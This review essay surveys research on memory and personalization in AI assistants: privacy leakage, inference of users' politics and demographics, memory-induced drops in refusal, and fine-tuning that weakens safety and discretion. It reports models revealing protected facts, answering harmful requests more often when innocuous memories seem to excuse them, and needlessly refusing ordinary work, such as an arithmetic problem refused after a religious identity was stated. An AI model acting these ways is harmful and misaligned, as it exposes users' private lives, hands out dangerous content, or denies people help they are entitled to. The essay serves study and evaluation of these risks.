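On the CIMemories tasks, a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, revealed about 26% of protected facts before this training and less than 5% after it. On new examples of the kind used in training, its score for withholding unnecessary facts rose from 58% to 85%, while its score for including necessary ones fell only from 66% to 64%, so the model was not merely saying less. The gain was smaller on PrivacyLens, which tests assistants that act through software tools. There, the leakage rate fell from 57% to 47%. The training data were synthetic and explicitly labeled, so the model may have learned norms that carry over only partly to less familiar situations. Still, the improvement is evidence that the failures in CIMemories are not an unavoidable result of giving models memory.

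### Messages that imply what they leave unsaid

A message can reveal a fact without naming it. In one example from Huang and colleagues, an assistant books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. A travel coordinator could easily guess the reason. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without saying what it was for.

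To measure this kind of leakage, Huang and colleagues had another model read only the reply and make up to three guesses about the sender's private attributes. To correct for lucky guesses, they subtracted the rate of correct guesses for replies written without the sensitive memories. Under the privacy instruction, the three models that almost never named the attribute still revealed it by implication in 16% to 25% of cases.

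Some of these hints concerned religion. A request to be back before sundown on Friday suggested that the user was Jewish, and a request for dishes cooked without wine suggested that the user was Muslim. In both cases, the assistant exposed the user's religious belief by accommodating a practical need.

Removing the name of the attribute from memory made little difference. In one experiment, the stored records implied the attribute without naming it, for example by listing insulin and glucose monitors but not diabetes. With GPT-6.1-Sol and the privacy instruction, the reader's first guess revealed the attribute in 20.6% of cases, compared with 21.0% when memory held the original records, most of which named it. The rate was 14.0% when memory held only a bare statement of the attribute. These figures combine health, religion and money, so they do not give a separate rate for beliefs. They do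 suggest that deleting "is Jewish" from an assistant's memory would achieve little if a record of kosher meals remained.

The test assumes an unusually attentive recipient, since the guessing model had instructions to look for private attributes, which a hotel clerk normally would not do. But the hotel could run incoming messages through a similar model at little cost.

### Facts that are sensitive only together

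In other cases, memories are sensitive only in combination. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note an appointment date and, in another conversation, mentions a booking code. A public directory entry in a later conversation explains that the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Together, the three show that the user is going to counseling there on that date. The paper's test set, MemJoin, contains 288 synthetic cases like this. Each ends with an ordinary request, such as one for a packing list or a message about a changed payment date, that the assistant can fulfill without stating the connection.

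Six memory systems stored the conversations and retrieved up to five items for the final request. The same model, Qwen3.5-9B, then answered the request three times, under a short instruction not to volunteer private facts. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the answers linked the right person to the sensitive service or attribute, the place and the date. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full conversations. The rates were lower with the memory systems partly because they had lost or failed to retrieve some of the facts. The system with the lowest disclosure rate supplied all three facts in only 60% of its trials.

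The links between memories mattered as much as their contents. The researchers replaced names and identifiers that appeared in several records with unrelated labels, then looked only at cases in which the service, place and date were all still visible. This replacement reduced disclosures from 25.6% to 8.7% of these cases when the model had the complete history.

Each attempted remedy had a drawback. Retrieving one item instead of five eliminated disclosure in the two memory systems tested, but one of them then completed only 13.2% of tasks, down from 20.1%. A second model that checked each answer before release removed nearly all the disclosures, but it was given information about what each task permitted, which a real product would need a way to obtain.

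The disclosure rates may not apply to the strongest assistants. Yang and colleagues tested small models, with at most 31 billion parameters, and even with memory, Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of the tasks. Other models judged the answers, with no systematic check by people. But the kind of risk the paper describes weakens the claim that users can protect themselves by inspecting and deleting what an assistant has saved. The nurse could read every entry and find nothing objectionable, because none contains the sensitive fact.

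### Inferring beliefs from ordinary remarks

Models can also infer people's political views from remarks on other subjects. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read Reddit users' comments in non-political communities and guess whether each user was a Republican or a Democrat. The model rated its confidence in each guess, and the researchers used the most confident guesses for each person. The F1 score, which combines the accuracy of the guesses with the share of each group that the model identified, was 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. On Debate.org, the score was 0.69. Comments about religion, economics and health revealed more about users' politics than comments about sports or fashion.

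The Reddit result probably overstates how well this would work on most people. Lee and colleagues chose users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic community, and these committed partisans may be easier to recognize than people with mixed or weakly held views. Public comments may also differ from what people type to an assistant.

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories in February 2026 from consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and analyzed those of 1,057 people. They removed messages in which users stated demographic facts about themselves, then had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, infer such facts from the rest. Its F1 score was 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. For 212 of the Indian users, they also compared the conversations with Google and YouTube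 histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about voting preference, age and education.

The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to infer from technical subjects that the user was a man, and it classified half of the women as men. It did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. Inference can therefore harm people by revealing something true that they chose not to share or by assigning them a trait they do not have.

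A rule that let an assistant store circumstances but not values would solve neither problem. If a model guesses the nurse's politics while answering and never saves the guess, it won't appear in her list of memories, so she can't correct it there.

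## Tests of how knowing a user's circumstances changes safety behavior

Harmless facts about a user's life can affect whether a model refuses dangerous requests, although people usually associate weaker safety behavior with a user's values.

### The same harmful requests, with and without memory

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with a test set called PS-Bench. They took the dialogue histories of ten invented people from an existing collection. The histories cover routines, hobbies, work and plans, and contain nothing malicious. Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) saved material from these conversations and retrieved three items for each new request.

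The 750 requests came mostly from established safety tests, with 100 each on hate speech, self-harm, medical crime and advice, financial crime and advice, abuse, unethical behavior and sexual content, and 50 on private data. Five models answered them with and without the retrieved memories, under otherwise identical instructions. An automatic detector counted an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise, followed the instruction and gave usable details. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled answers. Researchers call the share of requests answered harmfully the *attack success rate*, even in tests like this one that involve no attack.

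| Model | No memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

Every model gave harmful answers more often with each of the five memory systems than without memory. GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers nearly doubled with LDAgent, from 14.5% to 28.6%. The smallest rise was 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, and the largest was 21.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent.

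Guo and colleagues report these two extremes as increases of 15.8% and 243.7%. Such relative figures depend heavily on a model's rate without memory. With LDAgent, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ended up at similar rates, 28.1% and 30.9%, although the relative increases were 21% and 244%. GPT-4o-mini looks resistant to memory partly because it already answered many harmful requests without it.

The effect of memory also differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the self-harm requests without memory and to 39.8% with A-Mem. GPT-4o-mini's rate for abuse fell slightly with LDAgent, from 52% to 48.5%. The requests range from rude remarks about politicians to self-harm, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often memory would lead to serious injury.

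Training a model on one person's preferences can weaken its refusals, but in PS-Bench a few harmless sentences in the prompt were enough to do so without changing the model. This is strong evidence that values are not the only threat to safety behavior. It does not show that circumstances are the greater threat, because PS-Bench did not test memories containing only moral or political commitments.

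### How a harmless memory becomes an excuse

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to *intent legitimation*, in which harmless memories lead a model to treat a harmful request as innocent. In one of their examples, an assistant that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. The memories are true, the user has not tried to trick the assistant, and the request can be identical to one the model refuses without memory.

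The averages alone can't establish this explanation, because the prompts with memory were also longer. A further experiment supports it better. The researchers kept the harmful requests the same and added conversations on a single theme to a user's history: irritability, depression, disease, shortage of money or loneliness. The rate rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme, such as financial crime for a user short of money, and stayed level or fell in the others. Extra length alone would not produce that pattern, although only two users received each theme.

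Guo and colleagues conclude from this that the match between memory and request matters, rather than the amount of memory. Another of their experiments suggests that the amount matters too. When they increased the number of retrieved memories from one to ten, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 25.1% to 31.2% with LDAgent and from 26.4% to 31.9% with MemOS. The two results are compatible if retrieving more memories makes it more likely that one fits the request. Adding a profile of the user's traits to three memories also raised the rate with MemOS, from 28.7% to 35.4%, and from 21.8% to 33.0% for self-harm requests.

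People who want something dangerous may also describe it in terms of their own lives. To test such requests, Guo and colleagues had a model write 1,986 short harmful requests that fit particular users' possessions, trips and plans. Without memory, Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of them harmfully, about the same as for the standard requests, so the personal wording alone made little difference. With MemOS, the rate was 29.3%, compared with 23.2% for the standard requests. The effect was smaller for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 28.4% without memory to 31.8% with MemOS.

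The researchers suggest that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk. With Qwen3-235B and MemOS, the rate of harmful answers was highest, at 40.8%, for Deborah, a character who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for support. It was lowest, at 15.9%, for Evan, who mostly talks about his daily routine. But Deborah's rate was also higher than Evan's without memory, at 15.8% compared with 6.6%. Each character had a different set of requests, so the requests may explain part of the gap.

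Guo and colleagues also examined the numbers Qwen3-8B computes while processing a request, and identified the direction along which clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests differ most. The PS-Bench requests lay near the harmful end without memory and moved toward the harmless end when memories from A-Mem were added. This is consistent with the model representing the requests as more legitimate. However, adding any ordinary conversation to a prompt might cause the same shift, even if the conversation supplied no excuse. The analysis shows a correlation in one small model, which is weaker evidence than the experiment with themes.

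### Safer memory designs and a reminder

Guo and colleagues say Mem0 reduces safety the least because it stores more abstract memories, while A-Mem and MemOS keep detailed episodes and do worse. Mem0 did have the smallest rise for four of the five models, but A-Mem had the smallest for GPT-4o. Averaged over the five models, the rate was 13.4% without memory, 21.8% with Mem0 and about 25% to 26% with the other four systems. Adding even the safest memory system therefore made a bigger difference than switching between systems. The comparison can't show that abstraction helped, because the systems also differ in many other ways.

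A more direct remedy is to check the memories before using them. In the researchers' method, a model looks for retrieved memories that could excuse the request and writes a short reminder not to let personal information justify or soften a dangerous request. The assistant receives this reminder along with the memories. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem. The average relative reduction was 27.4%.

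Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that intent legitimation is a major cause of the lost safety. But for MemOS and MemU, the rate fell below the 23.1% that GPT-4o-mini had with no memory. If the reminder had only cancelled the influence of the memories, the rate would have returned to about 23.1%. The reminder probably also acts as a general instruction to refuse more often, which could reduce harmful answers whatever their cause.

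With MemOS and MemU, the assistant answered questions about past conversations roughly as well as before, but with A-Mem, its score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 24.4 to 15.3. The method may also have a drawback that such questions would not detect. The instructions for writing the reminder include expressions of hopelessness among the things that warrant a refusal to engage. A user who feels hopeless may be in more danger if the assistant refuses to engage than if it notices how she feels and responds.

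### Requests that are dangerous only for some users

A model should refuse the harmful requests in PS-Bench no matter who makes them. Ordering wine, however, is routine for most adults but risky for someone who is pregnant or has alcohol use disorder. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) defines a *user-specific unsafe response* as one that fulfills a request in a way that is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk. An assistant can avoid such a response only if it knows or can infer that the user belongs to that group.

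The U-SafeBench test set pairs 157 user profiles, based on medical conditions and criminal records, with 1,507 requests that are dangerous for those users. Another 429 requests come with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult without a criminal record. Each of 18 models received the profile with the request, and another model classified the answer as fulfilling or refusing the request.

On average, the models refused 18.6% of the dangerous requests and 18.4% of the requests from users with harmless profiles. The two sets contain different mixes of requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many models hardly took the profile into account. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best safety score, refusing 63.8% of the dangerous requests, though it also refused 30.5% of the harmless ones. Models did especially badly when asked to act for the user, for example by buying a product. They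 refused 9.9% of these dangerous requests, compared with 43.1% of dangerous questions.

Models seem to fail partly because they don't work out what a profile implies before answering. In and colleagues had 15 of the models write guidelines on what to avoid for the user, then answer with those guidelines in context. The average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, with little loss of helpfulness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 63.8% to 83.5%, but four of the models became less safe.

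However, refusal is not always the right answer. U-SafeBench scores refusal as correct when someone with an arson conviction asks how to start a fire quickly, even though that person might be going camping. It also has only two labels, so an answer that gives the information with a good warning would presumably count as fulfilling the request. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a strict standard rather than unsafe answers.

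### Advice for people in difficult situations

Most requests for advice call for an answer suited to the user's circumstances, rather than a refusal or a standard answer. Suppose the nurse asks how to cut her monthly spending. Advice to cook more at home is sensible for many people, but a list of cheap meals high in sugar could harm her. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in health and personal finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

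Researchers recruited people with professional experience in health care or financial advising to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Three models answered 48 questions that anyone might ask, without information about the clients. Another model, o3, then rated the safety of each answer twice on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

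When the judge knew the client's circumstances, the safety rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, and stayed the same or rose slightly for clients with low vulnerability. The judge rated the same answers both times, so the result shows that a safety test can miss risks if the judge doesn't know who will act on the advice, but not that a model with the same knowledge would have given better advice.

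Kempermann and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by adding one, three or five facts about the client to the question itself. With more facts, the rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the rating for a generic user. The results were similar whether the facts were the ones professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they were most likely to mention. The two selections largely overlapped, sharing an average of 4.5 of the five facts for health questions.

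Knowing the user's circumstances helped, but either the models didn't make full use of what they knew, or they needed more than five facts. The exact ratings are uncertain because the researchers did not check o3's judgments against experts' judgments. They also put the facts in the question rather than in a product's memory, where an assistant would have to retrieve them.

### What a 43.2% gain in safety measures

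Personal information made a larger difference in a test by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who report in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* that it improved safety scores by 43.2%. *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field by Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), cites this figure as evidence that judging safety the same way for every user has important limitations.

The test set, PENGUIN, contains 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic. The scenarios cover seven areas, including relationships, health, money and work. In one, a user asks whether to leave a partner of five years whom they still love. Six models answered each question with and without a profile of up to ten attributes: age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation, education, health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion. None of these is a political or religious commitment,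 so the study tests personalizing to circumstances.

GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well it fit the user. The safety score, the average of these three ratings, rose from 2.79 to 4.00. This gain of 1.21 points is about 30% of the scale's four-point range. A percentage change from the starting score would be somewhat arbitrary because the scale starts at 1.

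The score also covers empathy and how well an answer fits the user, which go beyond safety as most people understand it. A model can hardly fit its answer to the user without the profile, so some of the gain follows from how the score is defined. Empathy matters to a person in distress, but a warm answer may still contain bad advice. GPT-4o's ratings correlated closely with people's on a sample of 350 cases (r = 0.92), so they are probably reliable measures of safety in this broad sense. They are less useful for estimating how much injury the profiles would prevent.

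Some attributes were far more useful than others. In a sample of 1,000 scenarios, *Personalized Safety in LLMs* reports an average score of 3.12 without personal information, 3.33 with only the user's gender, and 3.97 with only the user's mental health. Current emotion and history of self-harm were almost as helpful as mental health. The most useful facts were among those people have the strongest reasons to keep private. An assistant that stored none of them would protect the user's privacy but be less likely to recognize a crisis.

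An assistant does not necessarily have to store facts about a user's circumstances to use them. Wu and colleagues also built a system that asks the user for the facts most likely to matter and stops when it has enough. It asked 2.7 questions on average and improved the models' scores by up to 31.6%. A user could answer for one conversation without letting the assistant keep the answers, but this would not help someone who doesn't want to discuss the subject at all.

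### An earlier test of stated identities

Before most of this work, *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) found that a single statement about the user could change how a model behaved. The study used 31 identities covering age, disability, race, gender, sexuality, religion and political affiliation. The prompt told the model it was a helpful assistant and then gave the user's identity, for example "I am Muslim".

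GPT-3.5 answered fewer unsafe requests when given any of the user identities than when given no information about the user. The size of the effect varied, and results differed between models. Across models, saying that the user was a minor typically increased safety, while saying that the user was non-binary tended to reduce it.

The extra caution could be foolish. In one case, a model that had been told the user was Muslim refused to solve an arithmetic problem about renovating and selling a house, on the grounds that this promoted illegal activity. For GPT-3.5, most identities also reduced accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics. To measure the overall variation, Vijjini and colleagues defined a personalization bias over a set of identities 𝒰,

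PB(𝒰) = √( E[ ‖f(u) − μ‖² ] ),

where f(u) lists the model's scores for identity u, here safety and accuracy, μ is the average of these lists, and E is the average over all identities in the set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80 for safety and 60 for accuracy with one identity, and 86 and 52 with another. The average is (83, 56), and each identity differs from it by 3 points in safety and 4 in accuracy. The bias is then √(3² + 4²) = 5. For the open models tested, it ranged from 1.63 to 4.76.

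At least in GPT-3.5, religion and party labels strengthened refusals, which is relevant to the claim that values weaken safety. But a label is only a rough sign of what a person values, the study did not ask the model to reflect the user's commitments in its answers, and the models are old. Still, personal information can make a model more or less cautious, and more caution does not always protect anyone.

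### Excuses and warnings

Personal information made models less safe in PS-Bench and safer in PENGUIN. Both studies tested GPT-4o and found these opposite effects, so differences between the models do not explain the results. A more likely explanation is that a model has to judge both the purpose of a request and the danger an answer would pose to this user, and a fact about the user's life can affect either judgment.

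Bayes' rule shows how a memory affects the judgment of purpose. The odds that a request is innocent, given a memory, are

odds before the memory × (how common the memory is among innocent askers ÷ how common it is among harmful askers).

Invented numbers can illustrate how memory should affect the response to the nurse's question about lethal doses of insulin. Without any memory of her, the chance that her purpose is innocent might be 50%. If hospital work is four times as common among people who ask this innocently as among those who intend harm, remembering her job raises that chance to 80%. The assistant would then be right to consider a professional reason more likely, but wrong to treat her job as proof. It would also be wrong to give the same weight to a memory that is equally common in both groups. A hiking habit, for example, does little to distinguish campers from arsonists.

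An answer can be dangerous even when the user has a plausible reason for asking. Suppose the assistant also remembers that the nurse has recently felt hopeless. Her job is still a plausible reason for the question, but she has insulin at home and could now die if the assistant is wrong about her purpose, so knowing about her mood should make it more careful.

A single memory can have both effects. Guo and colleagues used depression as one of the themes to make harmful requests seem more legitimate, while mental health was the most useful attribute in PENGUIN. Possibly, an assistant becomes both more accommodating and more protective when its memory shows that a user is suffering. Its answer might be rated highly for empathy and still give the user something dangerous. Memory can also make assistants more likely to agree with users generally, which would add to the problem.

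Withholding a user's circumstances from the model would prevent it from treating them as reasons to allow a risky request, but it would also hide facts that should make it more careful. For example, an assistant that doesn't know a user is pregnant might order her wine. Developers could instead let personal facts make the assistant more careful but never less. The assistant would estimate the risk of a request with and without its memories of the user and act on the higher estimate. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a related approach, a guardrail that uses the user's profile to judge whether an assistant's behavior is safe.

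Under such a rule, a nurse with a professional question would get no benefit from being a nurse, and people with a history of depression might be refused answers that other users get. Those refusals seem harder to justify, since they could teach people to hide facts that would help an assistant protect them. A careful answer that mentions the risk and offers support would often serve these users better, but it would earn no credit on tests that count only refusals.

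## Experiments that train models on individual preferences or values

Most products personalize with saved text, and deleting the text restores the original model. Training changes the model's parameters, so training on one user's preferences can also alter answers unrelated to those preferences. Luo and colleagues warn in their survey that further training on a user's data may gradually weaken a model's safety behavior, even if the data are harmless. Several experiments have found such damage, in some cases after training on data that involved no moral or political values.

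### The "personalization tax"

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods of learning preferences, counting as baselines an unmodified reward model and one trained on everybody's pooled choices. They used three datasets in which users choose between pairs of answers:

- *P-SOUPS* has six synthetic users with opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.
- *Personal-LLM* has eight synthetic users, each of them an existing reward model with its own tastes.
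- *TL;DR* has five people who chose between summaries of Reddit posts.

Personalization helped most where users disagreed. On P-SOUPS, the pooled reward model correctly predicted 49% of users' choices, no better than guessing, while the best personalized method reached 86%. One user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of this user's choices, compared with 71% for a model trained on that user alone. Refusing to personalize therefore disadvantages people with unusual preferences.

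To measure what a reward model loses when it is personalized, Dong and colleagues took one that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, which presents pairs of answers and counts how often the reward model gives the better one a higher score. In many of the safety pairs, the better answer refuses a dangerous request. The researchers call any loss on these tests a "personalization tax".

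| Dataset and training | Accuracy on users' choices, before and after | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | – | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS, one model per user | 51% → 66% | 82% | 77% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled choices | 51% → 49% | 70% | 58% |
| Personal-LLM, one model per user | 62% → 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled choices | 62% → 73% | 83% | 75% |
| TL;DR, one model per user | 65% → 65% | 93% | 84% |
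| TL;DR, pooled choices | 65% → 63% | 87% | 83% |

The paper reports declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but its detailed results for models trained on a single user show smaller declines. On P-SOUPS, these models lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. Their only 20-point loss was on ordinary chat. The safety loss is still serious, since the share of safety pairs they got wrong rose from 8% to 18%.

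On all three datasets, pooled training reduced safety and reasoning more than individual training did. If all the models started from the same safety-trained model, as seems likely, then "personalization tax" is a misleading name for the loss. A likely reason for the larger loss from pooled training on P-SOUPS is that a majority vote among users with opposite tastes is close to arbitrary. Training on arbitrary labels can weaken a model's safety and reasoning without teaching it anyone's preferences.

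Individual training did no harm on TL;DR, probably because there was little to learn. Each of the five people agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of the choices, and training on one person's choices didn't change the model's accuracy. On the other two datasets, accuracy rose by 15 points, and the change in the model's preferences also affected safety and reasoning. However, disagreement between users doesn't perfectly predict the loss. At least 30% of users disagreed with the majority on 27% of the TL;DR pairs, but on only 16% of the Personal-LLM pairs.

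The P-SOUPS result matters most for comparing personalization to circumstances with personalization to values. Its users differ in how expert, detailed and friendly they want answers to be, not in their moral, political or religious commitments, so moral disagreement can't explain the loss of safety. A policy that restricted training on users' values but not on their style preferences would have allowed P-SOUPS.

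Most of the study's tests used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small and old model by current standards. The synthetic users, unlike real people, never contradict themselves. RewardBench tests how a reward model ranks answers, not what an assistant says. Training an assistant with such a reward model might make its answers less cautious, but Dong and colleagues did not train one.

### Models trained on value profiles

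In *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 154 versions of Llama 2, each to match a different profile of scores from 1 to 6 on ten of Schwartz's basic values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, with one value or one group of related values at 6 and all the others at 1. The other 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey, but the researchers chose those who most resembled the extremes, so the profiles don't represent the public.

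To fit its profile, each model first learned to write arguments about social issues and then to rate its agreement with statements about values. The trained model answers as a person with that profile might. Imitating a person goes further than advising them, because the nurse may want a recommendation that respects her priorities but not a model that imitates her.

For comparison, the researchers trained separate copies of Llama 2 on two sets of general instructions, on grammar correction and on summaries of dialogues. They also described the value profiles in the prompt to a copy with no extra training. One test asked the models to complete sentences whose openings were chosen to provoke toxic text. The value-trained models produced at least one toxic completion in ten attempts for 30.9% of the openings, compared with 17.0% for the original model, 17.7% for the prompted one and 17.6% for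 the one trained on summaries. The figure was about 5% or 6% for the models trained on grammar or general instructions.

A second test measured the rate of negative statements about demographic groups. Every kind of further training raised it from the original model's 7.6%. Training on values raised it to 18.5%, less than the 22.4% for training on dialogue summaries.

Toxic training material doesn't explain the first result, since an automatic detector rated only 5 of more than 8,000 training arguments as potentially toxic. But none of the comparison datasets consisted of arguments about contested social issues. Learning to argue about abortion or immigration might make a model's language harsher whatever position it takes.

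A comparison among the 154 models avoids part of this problem, because all of them had the same kind of training and differed in their profiles. Choi and colleagues used regression to relate the strength of each value to the share of harmful answers in 25 categories. These are the associations they discuss:

| Value | More harmful answers | Fewer harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | – |
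| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Achievement | – | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | – |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | – |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | – |
| Security | – | Tailored financial advice |

Universalism (tolerance and concern for all people and nature) was associated with more deception, while power was associated with less. A developer could not have predicted these results by sorting values into good and bad ones. The nurse's commitment to independence is closest to self-direction, which is associated in the table only with sexual content, a category unrelated to vaccines.

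Choi and colleagues explain many of these patterns with research on people, such as studies that link hedonism to delinquency. But they proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and with ten values and 25 categories, some associations would appear by chance. They also trace some of the reductions to the training arguments. Arguments that appealed to power often included the claim that violence must be prevented, and a debate about entrapment linked stimulation with a strict attitude to crime. The apparent effect of a value may therefore come partly from the subjects discussed alongside it.

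Some values are also harder to teach than others. Across 152 profiles of real people, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found it hardest to steer models toward self-enhancement, the group of values that includes achievement and power. If a value shows little association with harm, the reason may be that the model did not learn it.

The evidence that value training makes models more harmful than the original is weaker for direct requests. For each of three kinds of harmful request, Choi and colleagues tested the 11 models most closely aligned with the value linked to that harm. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The value-trained models scored slightly lower than the original on all three: 4.10 against 4.31 for adult content, 3.43 against 3.51 for deception, and 3.50 against 3.94 for political campaigning. The original model already complied with many of these requests,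 so it was a poor baseline for measuring a loss of safety.

Telling the value-trained models to ignore the linked value lowered their scores by 0.74 to 1.65 points, more than telling them to be safe did. This is some evidence that the values influenced the answers. But the same instruction also lowered the original model's scores by up to 0.39 points, and the researchers did not report what happens when a model is told to ignore an unrelated value.

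### Traits that raise and lower refusals

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used one method to train models on 15 traits, including empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They searched four public datasets for pairs of answers in which only one expressed a given trait, and trained eight open models to prefer that answer. During the safety test, the prompt also told the model to express the trait.

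Training models for empathy, honesty, legality or privacy made them refuse harmful requests more often, while training for violence or deception made them refuse less often. Creativity reduced refusals the most. If further training weakened safety regardless of content, all the traits should have reduced refusals, so the results suggest that content matters. However, creativity is not a moral position, and none of these traits describes a user's commitments.

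The comparison is hard to interpret because the training sets ranged from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. Instructing a model to be deceptive could also make it refuse less often without any training.

Training can also make value-laden answers safer. *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) tested models playing harmful characters. Further training lowered a harmfulness score by 0.152 to 0.371 for two Qwen3 models, while their answers stayed fairly faithful to the character. Answers that ignored the character were much safer but no longer fit it. Harmfulness also varied with the values associated with the character.

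### Harmless training that damaged discretion

Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) used a better-matched comparison to study privacy in *Privacy Collapse*. They had a model write two equally effective answers to each of 3,000 requests to an office assistant. In one, the assistant asks permission before looking through emails, files or logs, and in the other it uses whatever seems relevant without asking. Neither answer contains an explicit privacy violation, because the assistant's role permits the access.

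The researchers trained one copy of each model on the cautious answers and another on the proactive ones. They then tested the models on PrivacyLens, which requires a model to judge whether sharing information suits the situation. Relative to the original model, accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% after proactive training and by less than 1.5% after cautious training. GPT-4o-mini had the largest relative fall, of up to 98.1%. Goel and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from roughly 90% to between 6% and 12%, although a relative fall of 98.1% would imply an even lower score. Random guessing would have picked the discreet option more often than that, so GPT-4o-mini had apparently learned to share. On CIMemories, the test of messages written from memory, the average fall was 15%.

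Ordinary datasets had smaller effects. Accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 20% to 24% after training on empathetic conversations and by 17% to 19% after training on customer support. Training on school mathematics had almost no effect. Training on code that prints its internal variables for debugging reduced accuracy by about 20%, although such code involves no social interaction. Goel and colleagues suggest that the models learned to treat any available information as fit to display.

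Adding invented demographic details to the empathetic conversations increased GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 33.3%, even though the training answers never misused the details. Adding financial details as well gave a loss of 28.5%, so more personal information did not always increase the loss. These details describe a user's circumstances, and including them in the training data was enough to make a model worse at keeping information private.

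Standard safety tests would have missed the problem. After training on empathetic conversations or customer support, the models' scores on AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. The damage seems to require changing the models' parameters, since putting up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt had no significant effect on privacy. In PS-Bench, by contrast, a few memories in the prompt weakened refusals.

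Goel and colleagues also looked for the training examples that pushed a model furthest from discretion. These tended to be first-person accounts of feelings and experiences that the assistant met with empathy and affirmation. A company might train on such conversations to make an assistant more personal. Removing the worst 10% of examples reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24.3% to 14.9%. Replacing half of the proactive office answers with cautious ones reduced its loss from 98.1% to 65%.

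### Value content or further training?

The behavior that the examples reward, whether or not anyone meant to teach it, explains more of these results than how narrow the training is or whether it teaches moral values. Narrow training does not always cause harm, since models kept their discretion after training on mathematics or cautious office answers. Training can also cause harm without teaching moral values, since style preferences lowered safety scores on P-SOUPS and office habits destroyed GPT-4o-mini's discretion. Contradictory examples may be a separate cause of harm, as the pooled P-SOUPS model suggests.

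It is unclear whether training on a user's moral values carries an additional danger. The study by Choi and colleagues comes closest to answering this, but its comparison datasets differ from its value arguments in subject and form as well as in values. A better control would change only the values, keeping the same questions, the same number of examples, and answers of similar length and tone.

For the nurse, researchers could train one copy of a model on answers that put bodily autonomy first and another on answers that give autonomy and the protection of patients equal weight. Let S₀ be the model's safety score before training, Sₙ its score after training on the balanced answers, and Sᵥ its score after training on the autonomy answers. The total loss then splits into two parts:

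S₀ − Sᵥ = (S₀ − Sₙ) + (Sₙ − Sᵥ).

The first part is the loss from further training on this material, and the second is the loss from the values it contains. In the office experiment by Goel and colleagues, the equivalent of the first part was close to zero, and almost all the loss came from the difference between proactive and cautious answers.

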